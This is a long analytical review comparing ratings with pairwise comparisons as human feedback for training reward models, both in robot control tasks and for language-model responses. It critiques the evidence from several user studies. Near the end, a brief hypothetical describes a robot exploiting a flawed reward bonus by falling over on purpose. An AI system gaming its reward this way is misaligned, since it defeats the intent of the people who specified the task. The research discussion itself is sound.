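With equal numbers of labels, using comparisons trains the reward model on twice as many clips as using ratings. R4 outperformed preference-based methods under this condition, and its advantage should grow if the number of clips viewed is equal, since those methods would lose half their labels. Comparisons did better than ratings in Baur and colleagues' grid worlds, but that result could change with equal viewing. The 64 comparisons there involved 128 trajectories and the 64 ratings involved 64, so a test with equal viewing would allow 32 comparisons.

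Rating and comparison tasks may also require different amounts of effort when raters view the same number of items. In the crowd experiments of Shah and colleagues, people finished the comparison tasks faster than the scoring tasks, even though each comparison involved two items. A researcher who pays raters by the hour would therefore want to give both methods the same amount of rater time, but simulated raters provide no data on how long people would take.

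For AI raters, the cost depends on the number of calls and the amount of material in each. With the same number of queries, Luu and colleagues' preference method processed twice as many images as the rating method in the manipulation tasks. Katkuri and colleagues' 728 pairs took 728 calls with one prompt per pair and 1,456 with two. Ranking four images at a time also took 728 calls, but each call contained twice as many images as a pair. Methods with the same number of "queries" can therefore differ in the number of calls, images and labels. In ALFRED, the difference in labels was probably about tenfold.

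### Raters that make no mistakes

A simulated rater with a threshold at 10 always puts clips with returns of 9.9 and 10.1 in different classes, and always picks the better one when asked to compare them. A person would probably see no difference. Experiments with such error-free labels can show how much information the labels carry and how well a loss uses it, but not whether people are more accurate at scoring or comparing. In Shah and colleagues' analysis, the choice between scores and comparisons depends on that difference in accuracy.

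Simulated raters also have the whole range of possible returns built in from the start. White and colleagues' rater can identify half the maximum return before the robot moves, whereas a person learns what that looks like during the session. The simulated rater's fixed standard favours ratings, because changes in a person's standard harm ratings more than comparisons.

Adding noise to simulated labels helps only if the noise resembles human error. The noise test in the R4 paper compares R4 only with RbRL, so it doesn't show how preference-based methods would perform with a similar error rate. In Baur and colleagues' standard tests, the simulated raters follow the same probability models that the algorithm assumes, which no human rater will do exactly.

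Metz and colleagues add random errors to the underlying rewards and derive all their kinds of feedback, including ratings and comparisons, from the result. Each comparison therefore contains the errors of two clips, as if the rater had scored each one first. Shah and colleagues' crowd experiments suggest that people compare more accurately than that, so simulations that use this method probably make human comparisons look worse than they are.

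## Experiments with people on control tasks

Simulated raters don't get tired or change their standards from one clip to the next, so only experiments with people can show how quickly and consistently people rate and compare clips. Such experiments are scarce. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of preference-based methods published from 2012 to 2024, which found that developers had tested fewer than half of the methods on anyone outside their own team.

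### Hired raters in 2017

Christiano and colleagues paid contractors to make comparisons, with one or two sentences of instructions for each task. The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average. At that speed, 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour, and training on that many nearly matched training on the true reward. Each of these results comes from a single run, and an author did the labelling for two of the eight robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah.

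Christiano and colleagues tested how useful human comparisons were by also training agents on error-free simulated ones. In the robotics tasks, human comparisons were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient, except in Ant, where they did better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In many Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run disagreed, and their uneven pace concentrated the labels on a few stages of the game. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

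Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in continuous control. They published no measurement of this, and their experiment on scores used a simulated rater, which is always consistent. Metz and colleagues write more cautiously that comparisons are widely used because people are "assumed" to find them easier.

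### The same people rating and comparing

White and colleagues had each participant give both ratings and comparisons. Of their 20 participants, 7 trained Cheetah, 7 trained a swimming robot called Swimmer, and 6 taught Hopper a backflip. None knew the tasks beforehand, so they first watched examples of good and bad behaviour. Each person then spent 30 minutes on ratings and 30 minutes on comparisons, in random order, with a questionnaire and a ten-minute break in between. The agent learned during the session and continued training until it reached 4 million steps.

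The rating scale had only two classes. The table gives the average speeds over all three tasks and what they imply for a 30-minute session.

| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per minute | 14.03 | 8.7 |
| Seconds per label | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Labels in 30 minutes | 421 | 261 |
| Clips viewed in 30 minutes | 421 | 522 |
| Maximum information, in bits | 421 | 261 |

Participants gave about 60% more ratings than comparisons, although they judged more clips when comparing. A two-class rating cannot carry more information than a comparison, so any information advantage for ratings came from how quickly people gave them. The study did not test whether ratings on a finer scale are more informative.

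The difference in speed was largest in Cheetah, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. White and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs of very similar clips. A program that avoided such pairs would probably have narrowed the gap. The contractors in 2017 needed only 3 to 5 seconds to compare clips as long as White's, about the time White's participants took to rate one. The contractors labelled hundreds or thousands of pairs per task, so practice may partly explain their speed.

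The interface also affects speed. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts used both an ordinary pairwise tool and one for comparing groups of behaviours, and gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time with the group tool. The same increase would raise the 8.7 comparisons per minute in White's study to 16.2, above the rate for ratings. However, preferences drawn from one group contain overlapping information, so 16 of them may carry less information than 16 separate comparisons. The group tool led to a better policy in seven of ten sessions, but if the tools were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time.

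The experts' preferences contradicted the true reward 10.8% of the time with the group tool and 12.8% with the pairwise one. Some of these contradictions may have been differences of opinion rather than mistakes. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) collected preferences from five volunteers and showed each clip's true return above it as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of the volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower return, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy.

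### Did ratings train better agents?

Averaged over the seven participants in each task, ratings did about as well as comparisons in Cheetah and at least as well in Swimmer. With ratings, the reward rose quickly early in training. An author of White's paper also trained both robots with each format, and ratings did better both times. However, each result is a single run by someone who knew which method the paper was proposing.

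In Cheetah, one participant's ratings produced an agent with a final reward below −10, while the other agents all ended with positive rewards, usually above 20. White and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't understand the task, and they present a second analysis with only the best three of seven participants for each task, in which ratings consistently did better than comparisons. But leaving out only the failed run would have kept six participants. Choosing people by their results also favours the more variable method. If two methods have the same average but one varies twice as much between users, its best three results will be about twice as far above the average. The results for all seven participants are therefore better evidence, and they show no clear winner in Cheetah.

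Hopper has no ready-made reward for backflips, so White and colleagues judged videos of the best policies. They found that both methods produced a backflip, and that the one learned from ratings looked more like what they had in mind. They don't describe judging the videos blind, and the best policy out of six is weak evidence of what a typical user would get.

### Effort

White and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask participants about mental demand, success, effort and frustration after each session, and then asked them to compare the two formats directly. Participants found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, and they felt more successful when giving ratings. They showed no overall preference when asked which format they liked more, though one person liked comparisons better because they were more challenging. White and colleagues conclude that liking is too subjective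 to be very informative, but feelings of discouragement and success are also subjective.

The answers may also reflect how well the agent was doing. It learned while participants were labelling, so they could see it improve. If it improved faster with ratings, participants would have had less reason to feel discouraged, even if the two questions were equally hard to answer.

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons provide some independent support in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*. They divided the ways people teach machines into showing, categorizing, sorting and evaluating, and tested them in two task domains. Evaluating was the most mentally demanding, while showing and categorizing were the least. This agrees with White's questionnaire if rating a clip using a few classes counts as categorizing and comparing clips counts as sorting. But giving a fine-grained score might be closer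 to evaluating, in which case the result would not favour ratings in general.

The human study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* measured workload only for ratings. Participants completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The average was 2.05, which the paper presents as evidence that ratings are a feasible kind of feedback. The researchers introduced the questionnaire after the first three of the eight participants had finished, so at most five completed it.

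People can find a short session of comparisons just as easy as giving ratings, so a low workload score for ratings doesn't show that comparisons are harder. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), people compared vibration patterns 40 times in just under 13 minutes and reported a workload of 3.71 on a scale from 0 to 20. That is 19% of the way up the scale, and the ratings score of 2.05 is 18% of the way up its own scale, though the two tasks have little in common.

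Fatigue may be a bigger problem in longer sessions. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study on personalising assistive robots, included a condition with 153 comparisons and stopped it after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. There were so many comparisons because participants had to compare every pair of robot settings in each context. Reward learning doesn't require this, since a reward model can generalise from a sample of pairs.

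### How many classes people can use

White and colleagues tested scales of two to eight classes in Cheetah, with one of the authors as the only rater and three runs per scale. Scales of three to seven classes worked better than those of two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that a rater can easily attach a meaning to each of a few classes, but not to each of many. With a single rater who knew the hypothesis, the test can't show how many classes other people could use well, but it does suggest that the two-class scale in the user study put ratings at a disadvantage.

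A larger study found no sign that finer scales slow participants down. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, recruited 90 crowdworkers to judge 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers answered "good" or "bad", and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. The task took an average of 29 minutes 22 seconds with two options and 29 minutes 56 seconds with eleven.

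In the human study of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, people chose their own number of rating classes. Seven participants rated clips of Reacher, in which a robot arm has to reach a target and stay there, and six rated clips of Hopper moving forward. They could replay or skip a clip, and could add a lower class if a clip was worse than any they had seen before. They used 4 to 12 classes, about six on average.

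The instructions may have made the ratings more consistent. For Hopper, they ranked four kinds of behaviour: falling immediately, standing briefly before falling, hopping once, and hopping several times. The Reacher instructions included a similar ranking. An experimenter can write such a ranking only if they already know the order of the behaviours, which is less likely in tasks where nobody can specify the reward.

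Even so, the ratings were strongly imbalanced, and some participants put only one clip in a class, which gives that clip's rating a large influence on R4. People also often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. The paper presents this as a sign that human ratings capture preferences the true reward leaves out. The ratings could equally be inconsistent, and the study can't distinguish the two explanations because nobody rated the same clip twice.

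The researchers kept 100 ratings per person and task, trained five reward models on them with each loss, and then trained a policy on each model. The table gives the average final returns.

| Task | R4 | Original RbRL loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −44.6 ± 5.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 1,410 ± 239 | 724 ± 364 | 0.006 |

R4 also learned faster in both tasks. The test statistics for Reacher fit five results per method instead of seven, so the test may leave out two participants. In Reacher, R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. These results are good evidence that R4 makes better use of people's ratings than the original loss does. Nobody in the study made comparisons, so the study doesn't show how R4 would do against a preference-based method with human raters.

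### Do people repeat their ratings?

White and colleagues leave measuring how consistently people rate to future work, but Yu and colleagues did measure it. The second hundred clips in their study were identical to the first hundred, and the participants weren't told. Three robotics experts in a pilot study did not notice the repetition. The table shows how often people gave the same answer both times, and the last column shows how often this would happen if they picked every answer at random with equal probability.

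| Feedback | Same answer | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad" | 76.3% | 50.0% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9.1% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 25.6% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40.5% |

People rarely repeated an exact score but usually came close. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in consistency between the two-option answers and the scores when scores within two points counted as a match. Judging by the chance rates in the last column, this tolerance does not seem too generous, although people who favour one part of the scale will match by chance more often than those rates.

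Of all the scores, 33% changed by one point, 20% by two and 22% by more than two. The noise test for R4 moved simulated ratings by only one class, so it did not cover the larger changes people make, at least on an eleven-point scale.

Many participants also changed their overall standard. The average answer moved by more than 5% of the scale's range for 33 of the 45 people given two answer options and 41 of the 45 given eleven. More than half of all participants became more generous, and a smaller number became stricter. The study can't separate the effects of fatigue from those of growing familiarity with the task.

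To see whether the scores were still useful, Yu and colleagues trained a TAMER agent on each participant's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. Agents trained on raw scores earned an average return 0.9 points lower than agents trained on "good" and "bad", where returns could range from −50 to 14. Yu and colleagues then applied a filter called STEADY, which allows for how each person uses the scale. It divides one person's scores into a positive and a negative group, placing each new score where it keeps the groups furthest apart, and gives more weight to scores that lie far from the other group. With this filter, agents trained on scores did better than agents trained on "good" and "bad" by 4.2 points.

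### Turning drifting scores into preferences

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) deals with raters' changing standards by using only the order of scores given close together. The data come from 50 people who watched an agent learn three video games and scored it continuously from −1 to 1, for five minutes in Bowling and ten minutes each in Find Treasure and Hide and Seek. An earlier method, GUIDE, trains a reward model to predict these scores so that the agent can keep learning after the person leaves.

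Suppose a person scores a poor move 0.2 and a good one 0.5 early in a session. Later they become stricter and score the same moves −0.4 and −0.1. A model that predicts the scores learns that the late good move is worse than the early poor one. Comparing only scores from the same period gives the right order both times.

Pref-GUIDE takes ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 pairs. It treats a difference below 5% of the scale as a tie and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the pairs. Ji and Chen tested this with the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, whose feedback had worked best in earlier research. The agents did better than GUIDE's in all three games, but with all 50 people they did slightly worse than GUIDE's in Find Treasure.

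Ji and Chen also show examples of nearly identical scenes, at least 100 steps apart, that the same person scored very differently. This could be drift, but random inconsistency would look the same. In Find Treasure, the same view can also deserve a different score once the agent has explored more of the map. Performance fell when they allowed pairs from anywhere in the session, which is better evidence for drift.

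A second version has the reward models of all 50 people vote on each pair and uses the share of votes as the label. It gave the best results in both groups, and in Find Treasure and Hide and Seek it beat a dense reward written by experts. But each agent learns from 50 people's feedback instead of one person's. Training a single model on everyone's pooled data is a fairer comparison. It did better than voting in only one of the three games, Bowling.

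The preferences in this study all came from scores, and nobody was asked to compare two clips. The results therefore support using the order of nearby scores over predicting their values, but they don't show that people would have given better information by making comparisons.

Researchers can also help raters keep to the same standard. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) had people score whole episodes of a button-pressing task from 0 to 10. Next to each new episode, the screen showed four earlier episodes with similar movements or predicted returns, along with their scores. Raters could correct old scores and skip difficult episodes.

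The program then turned the scores into pairs and gave the higher-scored episode a target probability that rose with the difference in score. The probability was 94% for a difference of one point and 99% for five points. About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy. Only two or four people took part (the paper gives both numbers), and none of them compared episodes directly, so the experiment did not measure the benefit of showing earlier episodes.

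In *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020), three people walked in a motorised exoskeleton, put each new gait in a category, and could also say whether they preferred it to the previous one. Because they had just tried the previous gait, a comparison required only one new trial, the same as a rating. The lowest category marked gaits that felt unsafe or uncomfortable, so the program could learn to avoid them, which it could not have done from comparisons alone. Preferences added detail about gaits in the same category. Li and colleagues expected the categories to be noisier than the preferences, because rating consistently requires remembering every earlier gait, and their simulations assumed this.

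## Texts that people both rated and compared

In the user study by White and colleagues, each person rated one set of clips and compared another, and the two kinds of label trained separate agents. The study therefore couldn't show whether ratings and comparisons of the same clip would agree. Researchers working on language models can make this check because they have collected both kinds of label on the same texts. A reward model for text gives the whole response one score, usually calculated from the network's internal state at the end of the response, so a label on a response directly informs the reward that the policy receives.

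### Translations rated and compared by students

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had university students judge machine translations of TED talks from German into English. Sixteen students rated 800 translations one at a time, from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Fourteen compared the same translations in 400 pairs and could answer "no preference". A quarter of the items appeared twice, to test whether people gave the same answer both times. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

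| Agreement (α) | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between people, each person's ratings standardised | 0.28 | – |
| Between people, least consistent people removed | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Between people, most disputed translations removed | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Of each person with themselves, average | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Agreement between people was equally low for ratings and comparisons. People were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). They found comparing slightly easier, giving it 5.7 against 4.8 for rating on a scale where 10 meant "very easy".

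Standardising each student's ratings removes differences in how they use the scale. If a strict student gives three translations 1, 2 and 3 and a lenient one gives them 3, 4 and 5, both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This works only if the students have seen translations of similar overall quality, since otherwise it also removes real differences in quality. A choice between two translations doesn't need this adjustment because it records only which one the student preferred.

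A later review of this work, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), describes ratings as more reliable than comparisons, citing figures of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. Those figures come from the 8 most consistent of 16 raters and the 5 most consistent of 14 comparers, selected with different cut-offs, and the ratings were also standardised. The full data support only the claim that ratings and comparisons were about equally reliable.

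Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of label, using least squares for the standardised ratings and the Bradley–Terry loss for the comparisons. They checked the models' scores for new translations against the number of edits needed to turn each into a reference translation. The rank correlation was −0.22 for ratings and −0.13 for comparisons, where −1 would be perfect. Training the translation system on these rewards raised its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons.

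Kreutzer and colleagues link this advantage to the reliability of the ratings. But when they replaced the students' labels with error-free simulated ones, the correlations were −0.26 and −0.13, a gap at least as large as before. The advantage must therefore come mainly from what the labels contain or how the models learn from them. The experiment is also a weak test of the human labels, because about 80% of each reward model's training batches came from 90,000 automatically scored translations.

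### How often the two labels disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) reported that ratings and comparisons of the same responses disagree about 60% of the time. Crowdworkers judged 500 pairs of responses written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen people rated single responses from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers pooled three people's answers per item, converted the ratings into preferences and checked whether these matched the comparisons. They repeated the test on 42,000 pairs with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge.

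| Verdicts from ratings and comparisons | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

In most of the disagreements, people's verdict was a tie in one format but not in the other. When there was a winner in both formats, the verdicts matched 66% of the time, which is still low. The overall match of 40.6% is not far above the 33% expected by chance, given how often each verdict came up.

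However, people also disagree a great deal when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth person's comparison matched the verdict of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a point if only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons match 63% of the time. Those ratings and comparisons were each pooled from three people, so they should match more often than one person's comparison matches the verdict of three others. The format may therefore still have some effect, but much of the 60% reflects ordinary disagreement between people. A further test supports this. Using the same seven-point scale, ratings given with both responses in view disagreed with ratings given one at a time on 58% of pairs.

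A year later, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found much closer agreement in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their annotators saw two responses, rated each for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and then chose one of six answers from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could not call a tie but could reject both responses as invalid. The pooled preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the pooled ratings.

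This design makes the ratings and preferences likely to agree. The same person gave both labels within minutes, had both responses in view while rating, and could base the preference on the ratings. Wang and colleagues also pooled only the three most similar preferences for each pair. Cohere's annotators followed the same sequence when evaluating *Command A* (2025), scoring each response from 1 to 5 before stating a preference. Neither design can show whether someone who had never rated the responses would make the same choices.

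In HelpSteer2, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, a difference the coarse rating scale missed. Less often, in 7.4% of the samples, the ratings differed but there was no overall preference, probably because annotators disagreed and their answers averaged out.

### The effect on evaluation

Bansal and colleagues also asked whether the evaluation format favours models trained with the same format. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. The table gives the gain in win rate over a randomly chosen Alpaca response, in percentage points.

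| People evaluated by | Reward model from ratings | Reward model from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Rating | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours training on feedback in the same format. The bottom row doesn't support this, because the difference there is only 0.7 points and a win rate over 553 instructions has a standard error of about 2 points. The lead of 5.9 points in the top row is about two standard errors, if the two win rates are treated as independent. The reward model trained on comparisons also had nearly twice as many labels, 46,500 against 24,600. A safer conclusion is that the apparent size of an improvement depends on how people judge it, which is a good reason to evaluate in both formats.

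### How reliable one judgement is

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured how many raters are needed to get a stable score. They showed people pairs of responses to 100 prompts, either as text or as synthetic speech. Participants rated each response on a slider from 1 to 100 with the numbers hidden, then chose the better one or called a tie.

For text, one person's rating had a reliability of 0.24, where 1 is perfect, and the average of about nine people's ratings had a reliability of 0.74. The two figures are connected by a standard formula, which gives the average of m ratings a reliability of mr/(1 + (m − 1)r) if one rating has reliability r. With r = 0.24, three ratings give 0.49 and four give 0.56. Asking people to choose between texts instead of rating them improved reliability little, if at all. Krippendorff's α for text was 0.23 for the slider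 ratings and 0.22 for the choices, almost the same as in Kreutzer's study eight years earlier.

Each participant's ratings and choices agreed well. When participants reading text picked a winner, their ratings differed by 42 points on average, compared with 3 points when they called a tie. As with HelpSteer2, they made the choice just after giving the ratings.

Broukhim and colleagues found no general drift in the ratings over a session of 20 pairs, whereas most of the people in Yu and colleagues' robot study changed their standard over 200 clips. Broukhim and colleagues looked for an average trend, so people who became stricter could have cancelled out people who became more lenient. Their participants did rate the response they saw first about 2.6 points lower than the second.

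Comparisons also change when people repeat them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people gave graded preferences and repeated them three days later. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, including 74% of those they had first answered "much better" and 59% of those they had first answered "slightly better". The sample is small, but the result suggests that slight preferences contain little stable information.

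### Reward models trained on matched labels

Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and preferences to compare reward models fairly. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large language model, on the same prompts and responses. They trained one version to predict the helpfulness rating by least squares, and others with the Bradley–Terry loss, with or without the strength of the preference. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model should score the better of two responses higher.

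| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings, least squares | 93.0% |
| Preferences, Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Preferences, Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5% |
| Preferences, Bradley–Terry weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7% |

The weighted version multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference, m, which ranges from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"). This emphasises clear preferences without requiring a particular gap between the scores. Suppose the chosen response is much better and its score is higher by 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31 and the weighted loss is 0.94, as if the pair appeared three times. The margin loss from Llama 2, with a margin of 3, is 2.13. If the gap is 5, the weighted loss falls to 0.02, while the margin loss is still 0.13 and pushes the scores further apart.

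Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. The results are consistent with this conclusion, but each accuracy has a standard error of roughly half a point, which is too large to rank the best versions. Training on ratings and then preferences gave the highest accuracy, and then adjusting the weights raised it to 94.1%, the top of the leaderboard in October 2024. That model learned from both sets of labels, so its lead of 0.7 points over training on ratings alone may come from having more data.

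RewardBench tests only whether a model ranks two responses in the right order, so having an absolute scale doesn't improve a model's result. The model trained on ratings typically gave scores between 0 and 4, with the same meanings as the annotators' ratings, so a developer could discard every response below 2. The best preference-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that converting ratings into preferences worked less well than collecting preferences directly.

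Liu and colleagues, whose theorem on graded comparisons appeared earlier, tested how much the number of grades matters. They used a large reward model as the teacher, which gave the probability that one response was better than the other. From these probabilities they drew labels with two, three or five grades, then trained two small language models on the labels. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench over five runs.

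| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two grades | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie as a third label. On held-out pairs from the training collection, the label formats differed by half a point or less, so finer labels helped mainly on unfamiliar data. In a separate test, replacing a quarter to three quarters of the labels with ties did little harm and sometimes helped, but both models performed at or below chance when trained only on ties.

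The simulated labels satisfy the condition of Liu and colleagues' theorem because they are designed so that their average matches the teacher's probability. People may not use the grades this way, and the repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* give reason to doubt that they do so for "slightly better".

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to state the strength of their preferences as amounts of money, which took an estimated 6–10% longer than a plain choice. In a simplified test, two language models differed on only three prompts, and annotators said which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. In full-scale training, the two methods chose the preferred response about equally often, at 52% with amounts and 51% with plain choices. When each pair was weighted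 by the amount people would pay, the figures were 57% and 53%.

### Judging one response or two at once

The format of the training labels doesn't determine how many responses a reward model evaluates at once. Like Bradley–Terry models, the language models in *PaTaRM* (2025) learn from preference pairs and then score single responses, though they write out an assessment first. The image-generation reward model in *Think Before You Score* (2026) is also trained on pairs and scores images one at a time, partly to save computation. Scoring 16 candidates individually takes 16 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 120.

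A judge can be more accurate when it sees both responses. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, AI judges scored responses more accurately when they saw two side by side, and they identified the preferred one up to 18 percentage points more often. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) found a smaller gain for generated driving scenes. A model that looked at two images together predicted 95% of preferences correctly, compared with 91% for one that scored each image alone.

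Seeing both responses can also make a judge focus on the wrong differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the response that an AI judge had rejected, making it sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judge then switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when comparing the two, but only 9% of the time when scoring each alone. When both responses followed the formatting instructions equally well, four judges gave them equal scores 85–93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons.

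Tripathi and colleagues recommend taking this into account when choosing a format. But a judge that gives most responses the same score will rarely change its verdict, even when it should. Anyone choosing a format therefore has to weigh resistance to irrelevant changes against sensitivity to real ones, and MENLO's side-by-side judges did better on sensitivity.

### From texts to robot clips

People are likely to differ in how they use a scale when they rate clips too, because they do so in other visual judgements. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Each expert's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons brought the experts somewhat closer to the group's consensus, although the share they judged to be ties ranged from 0% to 26%. If several people rate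 clips for one RbRL reward model, computing separate class boundaries for each person would serve much the same purpose as standardising did for Kreutzer's students.

The low agreement between people matters less when one person trains a robot to their own taste, because what matters then is how consistent that person is. The way clips are shown may matter more than researchers tend to assume. In Broukhim's study, readers and listeners judged the same words but favoured the same response for only 53 of 100 prompts. Changing the playback speed or camera angle could similarly affect judgements of a robot, though we can't tell from this study by how much.

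The results on matched reward models are harder to transfer to control tasks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model that had already learned a great deal about good and bad answers, using about 7,000 pairs. A reward model for a control task typically starts from random weights and has to be trained to identify which steps of a clip led to the judgement, with only a few hundred labels. White and colleagues proposed training on ratings before preferences for control tasks, but the benefit of doing this in text was small.

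Texts and control tasks also differ in how much the absolute level of a reward matters. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change which language model is best, because the model doesn't influence which prompts it receives. A robot's actions, however, determine which states it reaches next. If a reward model adds a bonus to every action taken while the robot is lying on its back, it still ranks the actions in that state correctly, but the robot can increase its reward by falling over. Ratings can correct such a bonus, but comparisons can do so only if some of them are between behaviour in different situations.
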